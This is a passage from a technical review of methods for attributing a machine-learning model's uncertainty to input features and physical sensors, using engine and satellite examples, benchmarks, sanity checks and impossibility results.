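Shapley values are useful here because clarifying one phrase can also clarify another. If the man is a robber, the bank is probably not a riverbank. If clarifying either phrase would remove the same 1 bit of uncertainty, a method that measures what each phrase adds once the other is clear would wrongly score both at zero, as it would with two identical exhaust sensors. The Shapley value gives each phrase half a bit.

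ShaQ uses language models to find ambiguous phrases, write possible clarifications, answer every clarified version of the prompt, and group answers with the same meaning. If the model misses an ambiguous phrase in the first step, that phrase cannot get a score. ShaQ also generates the clarifications for each phrase independently, so it may combine ones that do not fit together, such as a robber on a riverbank, even though its designers use this example to show that the phrases depend on each other.

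Lee and colleagues call this uncertainty aleatoric, but the user can often remove it by adding a sentence. In a simulated medical interview, a patient described their phlegm as "pretty dark", which ShaQ marked as ambiguous because it could mean either infection or blood. The doctor then asked whether there was blood in it.

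## From input features to physical sensors

Attribution methods score features, but an engineer repairs or replaces sensors. For Sharma's network, someone would have to reduce 360 scores to 12, one for each sensor. How they do this can change which sensor ranks highest.

### Adding up the scores

The scores for a time series form a grid, with one row per sensor and one column per time step. Suppose a monitor's stated variance is 2 above its baseline, and an attribution method divides the difference like this:

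| | Flight 1 | Flight 2 | Flight 3 | Signed total | Absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust temperature | +3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6 |
| Dust detector | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Both sensors | +4 | +0.5 | −2.5 | 2 | 8 |

Summing over time gives each sensor a score but doesn't show when its readings mattered. Summing over sensors shows that flight 1 raised the variance most, but not which sensor was responsible.

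The signed and absolute totals rank the two sensors in opposite orders. The temperature scores could come from a network that uses the change in temperature between flights 1 and 3. If the two readings are equally high, their effects cancel, and the signed total of 0 then correctly measures how far exhaust temperature widened this interval. The absolute total of 6 better indicates whether the network uses the sensor at all and how much an error in a single reading could distort its output.

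Absolute totals no longer add up to the change in variance (8 instead of 2), and they favour sensors with many readings. Thirty scores of 0.1 with random signs have an absolute total of 3, which would rank a sensor that contributes mostly noise above the dust detector. *LiteInception* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a fault-diagnosis system for light aircraft, still uses absolute gradients to choose sensors, so that positive and negative values don't cancel out. A supplier can report both totals instead of choosing between them.

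### Treating a sensor as one player

The Shapley calculation can score each sensor directly, which avoids adding up feature scores afterwards. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) uses the ordinary formula but makes each player a group of features, so that all the readings from one sensor become available together or not at all. This also needs much less computation. Sharma's 12 sensors have only 4,096 subsets, so there is no need to sample them.

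Jullum and colleagues prove that a group's score equals the sum of its features' scores if the model's output is a sum of separate parts, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. Engine sensors usually violate both conditions, and the group's score can then be far from the sum. Suppose the variance rises by 6 if all 30 temperature readings and one dust reading have their actual values, and stays at its baseline otherwise. When each reading is scored separately, the 31 readings are interchangeable, so each gets 6/31, or about 0.19. The temperature sensor's total is then 5.81 and the dust detector's is 0.19. When each sensor is scored as one player, both get 3. The equal split is more sensible because the increase needs both sensors, while the unequal split only reflects how many readings each sensor supplies.

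Someone still has to choose the groups, and Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by their practical meaning or by how strongly they depend on each other. They recommend trying several groupings. An engineer who wants to know what to repair needs one group per instrument. If two sensors are duplicates, she should also calculate a score for the pair, because the Shapley value splits the credit between them.

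A group can also be limited to part of the record. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) first groups variables that depend strongly on each other, then divides each group's record wherever the distribution of its readings shifts. It treats each group within each segment as a player, so an explanation might credit "the four exhaust temperatures during climb". In tests on artificial data with known patterns, its explanations overlapped with the true pattern 24% more than those of the best competing method. Kim and Park explain predictions, but their method works on any model that outputs a single number, so a supplier could also apply it to a variance. However, because it groups variables by statistical dependence, one group may contain several instruments, and the mechanic would still have to find the right one.

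### A satellite's gyroscope and star trackers

Scores for whole sensors can be hard to interpret, as a study of satellite navigation shows. A gyroscope measures how fast a satellite is turning, but its small errors accumulate. A star tracker measures the satellite's orientation from the stars, without drift but with more noise and fewer updates. In *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation*, De Lucas Alvarez, Laux and colleagues (2026) trained a network to correct a gyroscope using two star trackers.

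The data came from 100 simulated runs of just over three hours each. The network received one second of data at a time, with 72 features for the rotation rates that the three instruments each measured about three axes at eight time steps. The network returned a correction and a variance for each axis. The researchers also trained an ensemble of five networks and used the variance of their corrections as the epistemic uncertainty.

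The correction reduced the average error by 91% compared with the raw readings and by 82% compared with subtracting the average bias. Under normal conditions, intervals of one standard deviation contained 63.81% of the true values, against a nominal 68%, and intervals of two standard deviations contained 94.75%, against 95%. The intervals were therefore slightly too narrow, although the paper describes the calibration as conservative.

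De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues then simulated three levels of degradation. They added correlated noise and vibration to the readings, gave the gyroscope extra bias and drift, and froze the star trackers at their last value for 2, 5 or 15 seconds. The predicted variance rose with each level, but the ranges for different levels overlapped, and the intervals became too wide. Disagreement within the ensemble separated the levels much more clearly. It is unclear how well this result would apply to unfamiliar faults, because the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the ensembles were retrained on the degraded data.

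To find out which sensors mattered, the researchers applied integrated gradients to the correction and to the logarithm of the variance, then summed the scores over time and averaged them over many windows. The gyroscope dominated both outputs at every level of degradation, and its y-axis scored highest. The star trackers scored almost zero, even when their own readings were degraded. As conditions worsened, the variance grew but the pattern of scores hardly changed.

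De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues explain only the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. Ensemble disagreement was the better warning signal, but they leave tracing it to sensors for future work. The covariance method of Bley and colleagues would be one way to do this.

The averaging could also hide the star trackers' role if the scores were signed, but the paper does not specify whether they were signed or absolute. For example, an ideal network could calculate the gyroscope's error by subtracting the star tracker's reading from the gyroscope's. If the true rotation rate is r and the bias is b, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the gyroscope a score of r + b and the star tracker a score of −r. If the satellite turns equally often in both directions, r averages to zero. The gyroscope's average score is then b and the star tracker's is 0, although the network relies on both equally.

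Cancellation probably doesn't fully explain the published result, because the gyroscope also dominates the paper's examples of scores for single windows, before any summing. But these examples cover only the correction, so cancellation is still possible for the variance. Freezes may also have been too rare to affect the averages. If the stated freeze probability applies to each of the eight time steps per second, the star trackers were frozen about 1% of the time at the mildest level and less than 10% at the harshest.

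### Redundant or ignored

Even if the low scores are accurate, they could have several causes. The star trackers may be redundant because the gyroscope's readings already contain the information the network needs. Or the network may ignore them for another reason, such as a failure to learn how to use them or a lack of useful information in their readings. Attribution describes one trained network, and a sensor that the network puts no weight on gets a score of zero whatever the reason.

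The exhaust sensor from the two-sensor engine shows which test can separate them. Suppose the engine has a second exhaust sensor, and the network puts all its weight on the first. The second is either an exact duplicate or a broken instrument that has produced random numbers since the day it was fitted. On a dusty route, the results would be:

| Test | Second sensor is a duplicate | Second sensor is broken |
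|---|---|---|
| Attribution score of the second sensor | 0 | 0 |
| Variance after retraining without the second | 5 | 5 |
| Variance after retraining without the first | 5 | 14 |

Removing the low-scoring sensor does not show whether it is a duplicate or broken, because the variance stays at 5 in both cases. Removing the *dominant* sensor and retraining the model is the informative ablation (a test that removes part of a system), because the low-scoring sensor can take over the dominant sensor's role only if it is a duplicate.

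De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues recognise that their result needs an ablation study. They could not remove the gyroscope, because the network's task is to predict the gyroscope's own error. An equivalent test would make the gyroscope's information insufficient. In the original simulation, the gyroscope drifted by between 27° and 31° in every run, so a network could learn much of the error without any outside reference. If the drift varied widely between runs, the network would need the star trackers to tell drift from real rotation. Comparing ensembles trained on such data with and without the star trackers would show whether the trackers carry useful information that the original network did not need. If they do, a satellite whose gyroscope drifts in an unusual way could get bad corrections from the original network, even with two working star trackers.

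A quicker test is to shuffle the star trackers' readings between windows and rerun the existing network. If its corrections and variances barely change, the network isn't using the star trackers.

### Disturbing one sensor at a time

Another approach is to vary a sensor's reading and record how the model's uncertainty changes. Liu, Aieb and colleagues (2025) do this in *Feature-Level Uncertainty Response Analysis in Multi-Sensor Deep Learning Models*, using the Intel Lab data from a network of environmental sensors. They change one input in controlled steps. At each step, they run the model many times with Monte Carlo dropout and average the variance of its outputs. The resulting curves, one for each input at each sensor location, show the readings at which the model becomes less confident. They then interpolate between locations to map the uncertainty.

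A curve of variance against an input can be more useful than a single score for that input. For example, the variance might stay at 0.2 for temperatures up to 28 °C and then climb to 1.5 at 35 °C. The operator would suspect that the training data included few hot days and would collect more data on such days. A high score for "temperature" alone might have led her to replace a working thermometer. *Input parameter specific uncertainty quantification of deep learning models* (2025) also uses Monte Carlo dropout. It is aimed at industrial settings, where data are scarce and expensive, so it matters which data to collect next.

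For a sensor that supplies a time series, the engineer must decide how to disturb all the readings together. Adding the same amount to each reading simulates a calibration error, while adding independent noise to each simulates a worn or loose instrument. These two methods may produce very different curves.

Duplicate sensors can look critical when their readings are disturbed, even though they look useless when removed one at a time. Raising only one of them by 10 degrees gives the network a pair of readings absent from its training data, so the variance may jump. Large disturbances also move the inputs far from the training data, where dropout is least reliable.

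### Giving each sensor type its own output

The methods so far explain a network after its developers have built it. Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, instead builds a classifier with a separate output for each modality, or type of input, such as images or sound. Each output gives an amount of evidence e_k for each of K classes. Its lack of evidence, called vacuity, is

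u = K / (K + Σ e_k)

Suppose a vibration sensor provides 6 units of evidence that an engine is faulty and 2 that it is sound. Its vacuity is 2 / (2 + 8) = 0.2. A missing sensor provides no evidence, so its vacuity is 1. Dempster's rule then combines the evidence from all the modalities with evidence from a part of the network that processes them together. For each class, evidence a and b from two sources combine to give a + b + ab/K. If b is zero, the total is a, so the classifier can leave out a missing sensor without guessing its readings.

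The rule treats the sources as independent, so it counts the same evidence twice when sensors are duplicated. If a second vibration sensor always repeats the first, the combined evidence is 6 + 6 + 18 = 30 for "faulty" and 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 for "sound". The vacuity falls from 0.2 to 0.05, although the second sensor adds no information.

Moayedikia relies on a conformal step for coverage, not on this figure. The step turns the output into a set of possible classes, using a separate threshold for each combination of available modalities. The comparison method uses a single threshold for all combinations. Both methods are designed to include the true class 90% of the time. The three real datasets covered spoken and written digits, sentiment in videos, and humour in TED talks.

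| Dataset | Method | Coverage with all modalities | Coverage with some missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Single threshold | 89.3% | 66.7% |
| | Separate thresholds | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentiment | Single threshold | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| | Separate thresholds | 88.6% | 89.6% |
| Humour | Single threshold | 90.2% | 95.1% |
| | Separate thresholds | 90.7% | 90.1% |

Separate thresholds kept coverage close to 90% whether or not a modality was missing. The comparison on the digits probably exaggerates their advantage, because the cases used to set the single threshold evidently differed from the test cases, perhaps in how often a modality was missing. If the two sets had been similar, the single threshold would have covered about 90% of the test cases overall, but it covered only 74%.

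The good coverage also required large prediction sets. The sets for the digits contained 5.65 of the ten possible digits on average, compared with 1.79 for the single threshold. In the humour task, they contained an average of 1.72 of the two possible answers. Someone who ignored the data could reach 90% coverage there with an average of 1.8, by giving both answers four times out of five and guessing one answer the rest of the time.

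The vacuity scores are meant to identify the modality responsible for the uncertainty. A missing modality automatically has a vacuity of about 1, which adds no information because the classifier is already told which modalities are missing. A useless sensor also gets the same score as a vital one when it is missing. The combined vacuity is more informative. In the humour task, it was 0.065 with all the modalities, 0.075 without audio, 0.082 without video and 0.190 without text. Losing the text therefore mattered most, which makes sense for jokes. Moayedikia cautions that these are correlations and do not guarantee that recovering a missing modality would narrow the set in a particular case.

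The method would need some changes to monitor an engine. It handles categories, so it could name a failing component but not predict remaining life. It would also miss a sensor stuck at a normal value, since that sensor is still present and may supply plenty of misleading evidence. Finally, it needs about 100 labelled cases for every combination of available sensors to set a stable threshold. Three sensor types have only 7 combinations, but the 16 inputs in Nemani and colleagues' engine monitor have 65,535, which would require more than 6 million cases. Moayedikia suggests pooling similar combinations when there are five or more types, but pooling weakens the guarantee.

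### Keeping only the sensors on which methods agree

Since every method has weaknesses, some engineers accept a sensor as important only if several methods select it. Wei and colleagues do this twice with records from Cessna 172 aircraft at a flight school. Their system explains its diagnosis of which of 19 faults an aircraft has, not the uncertainty of that diagnosis, but a supplier could apply the same procedure to a variance output.

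Wei and colleagues first reduced the aircraft's 23 sensor channels to 15. They ranked the channels by three measures: statistical dependence on the fault, the size of the gradients, and the weights that part of the network learned to give each channel. They then combined the rankings with their knowledge of the engine. The two fuel gauges, for example, ranked high on statistical dependence but low on the other two measures. They concluded that the fuel level reflected the length of the flight, which happened to be associated with certain faults. Without the eight rejected channels, the accuracy of a larger reference network rose from 69.7% to 77.6%.

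This is a substantial improvement, but agreement between methods accounts for only part of the selection. Wei and colleagues rejected four channels, including airspeed and altitude, on the physical grounds that they reflect the flight rather than the engine's health. They add that these readings are consequences of faults, not causes, but this is a weak reason for leaving them out because diagnosis relies on the consequences of faults. They also kept exhaust temperature, although a high reading can be a consequence of a fault too.

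Wei and colleagues also used agreement to explain the diagnoses. For each fault, they took 30 correctly classified flights and applied four attribution methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM (which uses the network's last layer of internal features) and occlusion (which blanks out part of the input). They listed the five most important sensors according to each method and counted only those on all four lists as key sensors. For an oil cooler that needed maintenance, the three key sensors measured two cylinder head temperatures and the main battery current. For two faults in the air intake, no sensor was on all four lists.

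If the methods had picked five of the 15 sensors at random, they would have agreed on at least one sensor for about 3 of the 19 faults. They did so for 17. This rules out chance, but it doesn't establish that the shared sensors are the right ones, because the methods have common weaknesses. Three of the four use gradients. Integrated gradients and occlusion both compare a reading with zero, which is the lowest value on record after rescaling, so both are more likely to pick a sensor that normally reads far above its minimum. Battery current was a key sensor for nine faults. It may be a good general indicator of engine load, as Wei and colleagues believe, but a sensor that appears in so many explanations does little to help a mechanic identify the fault.

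The rule can also discard sensors that matter. If two sensors carry the same information and the methods choose different ones, neither will be on all four lists. An empty result is still useful if the mechanic takes it to mean that the methods could not single out a sensor, not that no sensor mattered.

### Evidence from real equipment

The Cessna records come from ordinary flights, so they are a harder test than simulated data. The system's first stage, which only decides whether a flight shows a fault, caught 83% of the faulty flights. The system is designed to analyse flights after landing, and Wei and colleagues tested it on past records. They did not test whether mechanics who inspected the key sensors found faults sooner.

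In manufacturing, *Uncertainty-Aware Feature Importance in Deep-Drawing Using Entropy-PFI on Production Data* (2026) does explain uncertainty. Deep drawing presses sheet metal into shapes such as car panels. The study uses records of more than 46,000 production cycles and a model with 19 inputs. Its method shuffles one input's values between cycles and measures how the entropy of the predictions changes. The method detected added noise and calibration drift, and it distinguished correlated signals that made the model more robust from harmful ones. The study reports that the method was more faithful to the uncertainty than SHAP and ordinary permutation importance. This is expected if the researchers used those two in their usual form, which explains predictions.

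*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) separates the contributions of a car's camera, radar and lidar to a model's prediction. It approximates each layer of the network by a linear calculation, so it can keep the sensors' signals apart all the way to the output. This gives each sensor's share of the prediction without adding up scores for thousands of pixels. The paper tests the method on nuScenes, a standard collection of recorded drives. The method explains the predictions but not their uncertainty.

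*Monte Carlo ExtremalMask* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) addresses a different problem in critical care, the uncertainty of the attributions themselves. It repeats the attribution with Monte Carlo dropout and measures how much the importance of each vital sign at each moment varies. A doctor could learn from this that the importance of a patient's heart rate is uncertain, but not whether the heart rate makes the prediction uncertain.

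## Whether an attribution is correct

For a real engine, nobody knows which sensors account for the uncertainty, so an attribution cannot be checked against a known answer. Instead, researchers mainly either create the uncertainty themselves and check whether a method finds its source, or alter the features with the highest scores and check whether the model's uncertainty changes.

The two tests can give different results for the same explanation, because the explanation may be faithful to a network that has learned the wrong source of the uncertainty.

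### The planted-noise benchmark

Iversen and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 75 features and chose five of them to control the noise. In the simple version, the standard deviation of the noise is the absolute value of the five features' sum. In the complex version, it comes from a polynomial with 21 terms, including squares and products. They trained the networks on 32,000 cases.

The researchers also used three real datasets: quality ratings for 1,599 red wines, 13,750 records from the Ailerons dataset, and the academic performance of 21,790 law students (LSAT). They gave each dataset five random features and added noise that depended on those features to the outcome. For the complex version, they copied every training record 50 times, with new noise each time. An airline could run the same check by adding a channel of random numbers to its records, adding more noise to the recorded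 lifetimes when the channel's value is high, and retraining the monitor.

The benchmark has four measures:

- The share of true drivers found is the fraction of the five planted features that appear among the five highest scores for a case.
- The share of attribution is the part of the total score that goes to the planted features.
- Stability is the largest change in the scores, relative to the change in the inputs, over 100 small changes to a case.
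- Loss of error prediction tests faithfulness. A good variance estimate is high where the squared errors are high, so the two should be correlated. The researchers add random noise to the three features with the highest average scores, recalculate the variances and see how far the correlation falls.

The table gives the share of true drivers found. The first three rows are versions of variance feature attribution, which explains a network's variance output. The last row is the score a random ranking would get.

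| Method | Artificial, simple | Artificial, complex | Wine, complex | Ailerons, complex | LSAT, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance with SHAP | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Variance with LRP | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Variance with integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| InfoSHAP | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| CLUE | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
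| Random ranking | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.11 | up to 0.56 |

CLUE did no better than chance on the artificial data, but its results depended heavily on which cases were used. It found 85% of the drivers when its scores were averaged over the 200 most uncertain cases, and only 5% when they were averaged over 200 random cases. This fits CLUE's design, which searches for a more certain input.

The lead over InfoSHAP is harder to interpret. CLUE and the variance methods explained the same neural network, but InfoSHAP explained decision trees, so the difference between 0.70 and 0.49 could come from the models as well as the explanations. InfoSHAP's trees may also have needed more data to learn the variance. With the original amount of data and simple noise, InfoSHAP scored only 0.52 on Ailerons, but it caught up on both Ailerons and LSAT when it had 50 copies of each training record.

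On the complex artificial data, the best method, the variance method with SHAP, gave only 44% of its attribution to the true drivers of the noise, compared with 26% for InfoSHAP and 7% for CLUE. An engineer who read the whole list of scores would therefore see many small scores for features unrelated to the noise. The benchmark doesn't show whether those scores come from the network or from the explanation.

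The SHAP and integrated-gradients versions were generally the most stable, although the ranking of the methods varied between datasets. Stability alone is weak evidence that an attribution is correct, because a method that gave every engine the same scores would be perfectly stable.

In the test of error prediction, the correlation on the artificial data fell by 0.15 to 0.17 for the three variance methods, 0.08 for InfoSHAP and 0.01 for CLUE. On the wine data, which had no planted noise in this test, the change was between −0.004 and +0.003 for every method. Iversen and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset of 1,599 records, which makes the uncertainty hard to learn. If so, even a perfect explanation would score about zero, because the network's variances barely correlate with its errors and there is little correlation to lose. The result therefore doesn't show that the explanations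 were wrong, and this test may be unable to distinguish good explanations from bad ones on a dataset this small.

In the image test, the researchers placed two handwritten digits on one canvas. A white digit set the mean of the outcome and a grey digit set its standard deviation, so with a white 7 and a grey 3, the outcome was drawn at random from a bell curve centred on 7 with a standard deviation of 3. An explanation of the variance should therefore highlight the grey digit. The share of attribution on that digit was 94% for LRP, 55% for InfoSHAP, 54% for SHAP, 43% for CLUE and 38% for integrated gradients. SHAP had performed best on tabular data but did much worse than LRP here, so a good result on one type of data is weak evidence about another. The network also had separate branches for the mean and the variance, which probably made the two digits easier to separate.

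Iversen and colleagues designed the benchmark and the method that performed best on it, and wrote their own version of InfoSHAP for predicting quantities. They published the code and images, so others can repeat the comparison. The benchmark covers only aleatoric uncertainty, and it uses separate features to control the noise and the mean. On a real engine, exhaust temperature might affect both, so a method that mistakenly explained the prediction instead of its uncertainty could still identify the right sensor.

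### Removing the features with the highest scores

Bley and colleagues evaluated their covariance method, which explains disagreement within an ensemble, mostly by removing features rather than planting anything. They removed features one at a time, from the highest score down, replacing each value with one that was plausible given the remaining features. After each removal, they recalculated the variance among the models. If the scores are right, the variance should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the variance curve.

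The tests used ensembles of ten networks on seven datasets, with the 100 most uncertain test cases from each. The average area (lower is better) was 0.269 for the best version of the method, which uses LRP and keeps only the diagonal of the matrix. It was 0.303 for sampled Shapley values and 0.482 for plain gradients. Ordinary LRP, applied directly to the variance, scored 0.288, so the covariance step improved the result only modestly. The four methods ranked in the same order with Monte Carlo dropout.

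Their face classifier comes closer to a test with a known answer, because they removed every picture of someone wearing glasses from the training data, and in a second experiment every picture of someone wearing a hat. But they examined the 100 faces whose uncertainty fell most after further training, where the missing item was most likely to be the cause of the uncertainty. They also tried only their own method on these faces.

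These results cannot be compared with the planted-noise scores, so the two studies don't show which method an airline should use. Iversen and colleagues left out the covariance method because it doesn't explain aleatoric uncertainty, and the networks that Bley and colleagues used have no variance output to explain.

Removal tests can also mislead. Replacing a reading may create a combination that was not in the model's training data, so removing the true source of uncertainty can make the model more uncertain. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* raises this problem and applies eight measures to versions of the covariance method, using data on wine quality and handwritten digits. On the wine data, the version with sampled Shapley values looked the most stable under small changes to the input. However, repeated runs on the same input gave almost unrelated rankings, with a rank correlation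 of about 0.01, compared with at least 0.96 for versions based on gradients or LRP.

The study also measures in two ways whether the right features' scores reflect the uncertainty. The first is whether a feature's rank rises when its value is pushed far outside the normal range. The second is how closely the scores match an analytical approximation. Across cases, the two measures were almost uncorrelated. A supplier could therefore choose a measure that makes its product look good, so a buyer should ask for several.

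### Randomisation tests

An explanation might not depend on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using attributions for image pixels. The first replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. If an explanation describes what the original network learned, it should change in both tests.

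Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its maps barely changed when the model's weights were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that such methods cannot help debug a model.

After the researchers randomised several layers, integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird and the sizes of the scores kept a similar ranking, but their signs became unrelated to the original ones. This can happen when a method multiplies by the input. For example, a linear monitor might have two scaled readings, 10 and 1, and weights drawn at random from the same bell curve centred on zero. Each feature's score is its weight times its reading. Ignoring signs, the first feature has the larger score in 94% of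 such untrained monitors, but its score is positive in only half of them.

Later work has weakened the conclusions one can draw from these tests. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, make two objections:

- Pure noise passes. Two random maps have nothing in common, so a method that ignored the network and drew its scores at random would get an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which may be part of the reason they did well.
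- A faithful explanation should sometimes stay similar. If the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, the network ignores it whatever happens in the layers above. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, even the outputs may hardly change when a layer becomes random.

Binder and colleagues also hid parts of the images to see which methods had found the pixels that mattered. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, which had ranked above them in the randomisation test.

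The choice of task also affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on these images. However, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all methods that leave gradients unmodified responded to random weights, which agrees with the original suspicion of guided backpropagation.

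Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed greatly when the model's weights were randomised, and takes this as a sign that they show what the model "sees". That conclusion is too strong, because noise would have changed just as much. The test is more useful for finding reasons to doubt an explanation than for confirming one. For example, a supplier could randomise every layer of an engine monitor, which largely avoids the problem of intact lower layers, and then explain its variance again. If the dust detector's score stayed the same, the engineer would have good reason to doubt that the score described the monitor.

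### The impossibility theorem

SHAP and integrated gradients are popular partly because their scores satisfy exact mathematical conditions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that two of these conditions leave the scores unable to answer a question that users often ask, which is how the output would change if a reading changed. The theorem has four premises:

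1. The method is complete, so the scores sum to the output minus its average over the baseline.
2. The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.
3. The baseline includes readings outside the range around the present reading that the user is asking about.
4. The model could be any of a rich class of functions, roughly those that can take any shape near the present reading and bend freely elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

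Suppose we use the scores to decide whether a higher temperature would raise the output. Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of answering correctly when it would, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of answering correctly when it would not. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "yes" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so the total is 1 either way. The theorem shows that, under the four premises, no rule based on the scores can achieve a total above 1, so by this measure the scores are no better than guessing.

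The stated variance of two imaginary monitors shows why. Each has a single input, the exhaust temperature in degrees above the baseline.

| Temperature | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, monitor A | 1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Variance, monitor B | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Two monitors have an engine's temperature as their only feature. At 10 degrees, both give a variance of 3, compared with 1 at the baseline, so completeness fixes the score at 3 − 1 = +2 for both. But cooling the engine by one degree would lower the variance to 2.8 in monitor A and raise it to 4 in monitor B. An engineer who has only the score cannot tell which monitor she has. The general proof works the same way, by keeping the model fixed near the current reading and changing it elsewhere to give the score any desired value.

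The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues found that attribution methods can also fail at two tasks on real networks, not just on contrived functions like monitor B. Using ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, they tested whether the scores showed which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to a feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for inputs near the case, sometimes did much better on tabular data but not on images.

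A better defence is that the scores correctly measure the effect of the present temperature compared with the baseline, which is to raise the variance by 2 in both monitors. They mislead only when the engineer uses them to predict the effect of a small change. The theorem does not apply to attribution for linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere.

Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to change the reading and run the model again. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and the aim is to detect whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by 1%. By their formula, five runs at random points give a 92% chance of success for one feature. For ten features that may act together, they estimate that a chance of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The method is therefore slow for an image, though it takes little computation for one temperature sensor.

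### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues (2022) studied the disagreement problem, their term for attribution methods explaining the same prediction differently. *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) describes two measures from that study. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that are in the same position in both. If one method's top three features are temperature, dust and core speed, in that order, and another's are dust, temperature and fuel flow, their feature agreement is two thirds and their rank agreement is zero.

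As the two-sensor engine showed, correct methods can give different scores when they explain different quantities, so the difference between the engineer's two lists doesn't by itself show that either method is wrong. Koenen and colleagues list quantities that published Shapley methods explain. Besides variance and entropy, these include the model's residuals, the width of its prediction interval and its variance when the inputs change slightly.

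Once the supplier has matched these choices, any remaining difference between two estimates of the same Shapley values must come from approximation, and more computation should shrink it. If it doesn't shrink, one of the programs probably has a fault.

### The uncertainty of the attribution itself

Many methods estimate their scores by random sampling, so the scores differ slightly each time. The simplest way to measure this variation is to repeat the explanation with different random seeds and calculate the standard deviation of each score. For the hot, dusty day discussed earlier, dust adds either 1 or 2 to the variance, depending on the order in which the readings become available, and its Shapley value is 1.5. An estimate from 25 randomly sampled orders has a standard error of 0.1, so it will usually lie between 1.3 and 1.7. With 2,500 orders, the standard error falls to 0.01.

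Madaan and colleagues compared repeated runs of several methods, using a scale on which 0 means that every run ranks the features identically and 1 means that the rankings have nothing in common. On medical records with eight features, KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, scored 0.06 and LIME 0.16. On artificial data with 100 features, LIME rose to 0.57 and KernelSHAP to 0.99. KernelSHAP's attributions on the artificial data had confidence intervals about 10⁴⁴ wide, so the calculation had evidently failed, and the 0.99 does not reflect ordinary sampling error. Important features were no more stable than unimportant ones, so users who look only at the top-ranked features do not avoid the instability.

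More sampling removes this kind of error but not the variation that comes from training. If a supplier retrains a monitor with a different random seed, correlated sensors can change places in the ranking even when every score is an exact Shapley value. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. It also proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. Equally good models use the features in opposite orders, so a ranking that stays the same after retraining must be wrong about some of the models unless it declares the features tied.

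Caraker and colleagues identify sensors that should be treated as tied by training at least five models and dividing the average difference between two sensors' scores by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, the order is unreliable. For example, if exhaust temperature's score exceeds turbine temperature's by 0.8, −0.5, 0.3, −0.6 and 0.4 in five models, the average difference is 0.08 and the ratio is about 0.3, so the engineer should ignore the order. They recommend averaging the scores of 25 or more models. The average shows more reliably which sensors matter for the task, but an airline has only one of those models installed, and the average may not describe that model well.

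In the earlier example of three monitors, exhaust temperature's diagonal entry in Bley and colleagues' matrix was 6. This variance between models is temperature's score for the epistemic uncertainty, but it also measures how uncertain the explanation of the prediction is. The two are the same only if the attribution method has no random error of its own. Sampled Shapley values add sampling noise to the variance, which probably explains why the rankings in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* changed so much between runs.

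That score of 6 is very uncertain. If the contributions are normally distributed across models, a variance estimated from three models has a standard error as large as the variance itself. With ten models the standard error is 47% of the variance, and with 50 it is 20%. Before an airline acts on a small difference between two sensors' scores, its supplier should train several separate ensembles and check that the difference appears in all of them. The conformal ranges that Watson and colleagues calculate do not replace this check, because they describe how a feature's score varies from one case to another, not how wrong the score for this engine might be.

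## When trust in a model is justified

Developers often offer explanations to make users trust a model, but more trust is an improvement only if the model deserves it. The engineer whose monitor predicts an engine life of 40 cycles needs to know whether the monitor deserves her trust for that engine. Whether a correct list of sensor scores helps her find out depends on four notions that are easy to confuse: trust, reliance, trustworthiness and justified trust.

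### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people use automatic systems, defines trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of following the machine's output. Trust makes reliance more likely, but other factors also affect it. For example, a planner may trust the monitor but have no time to consult it.

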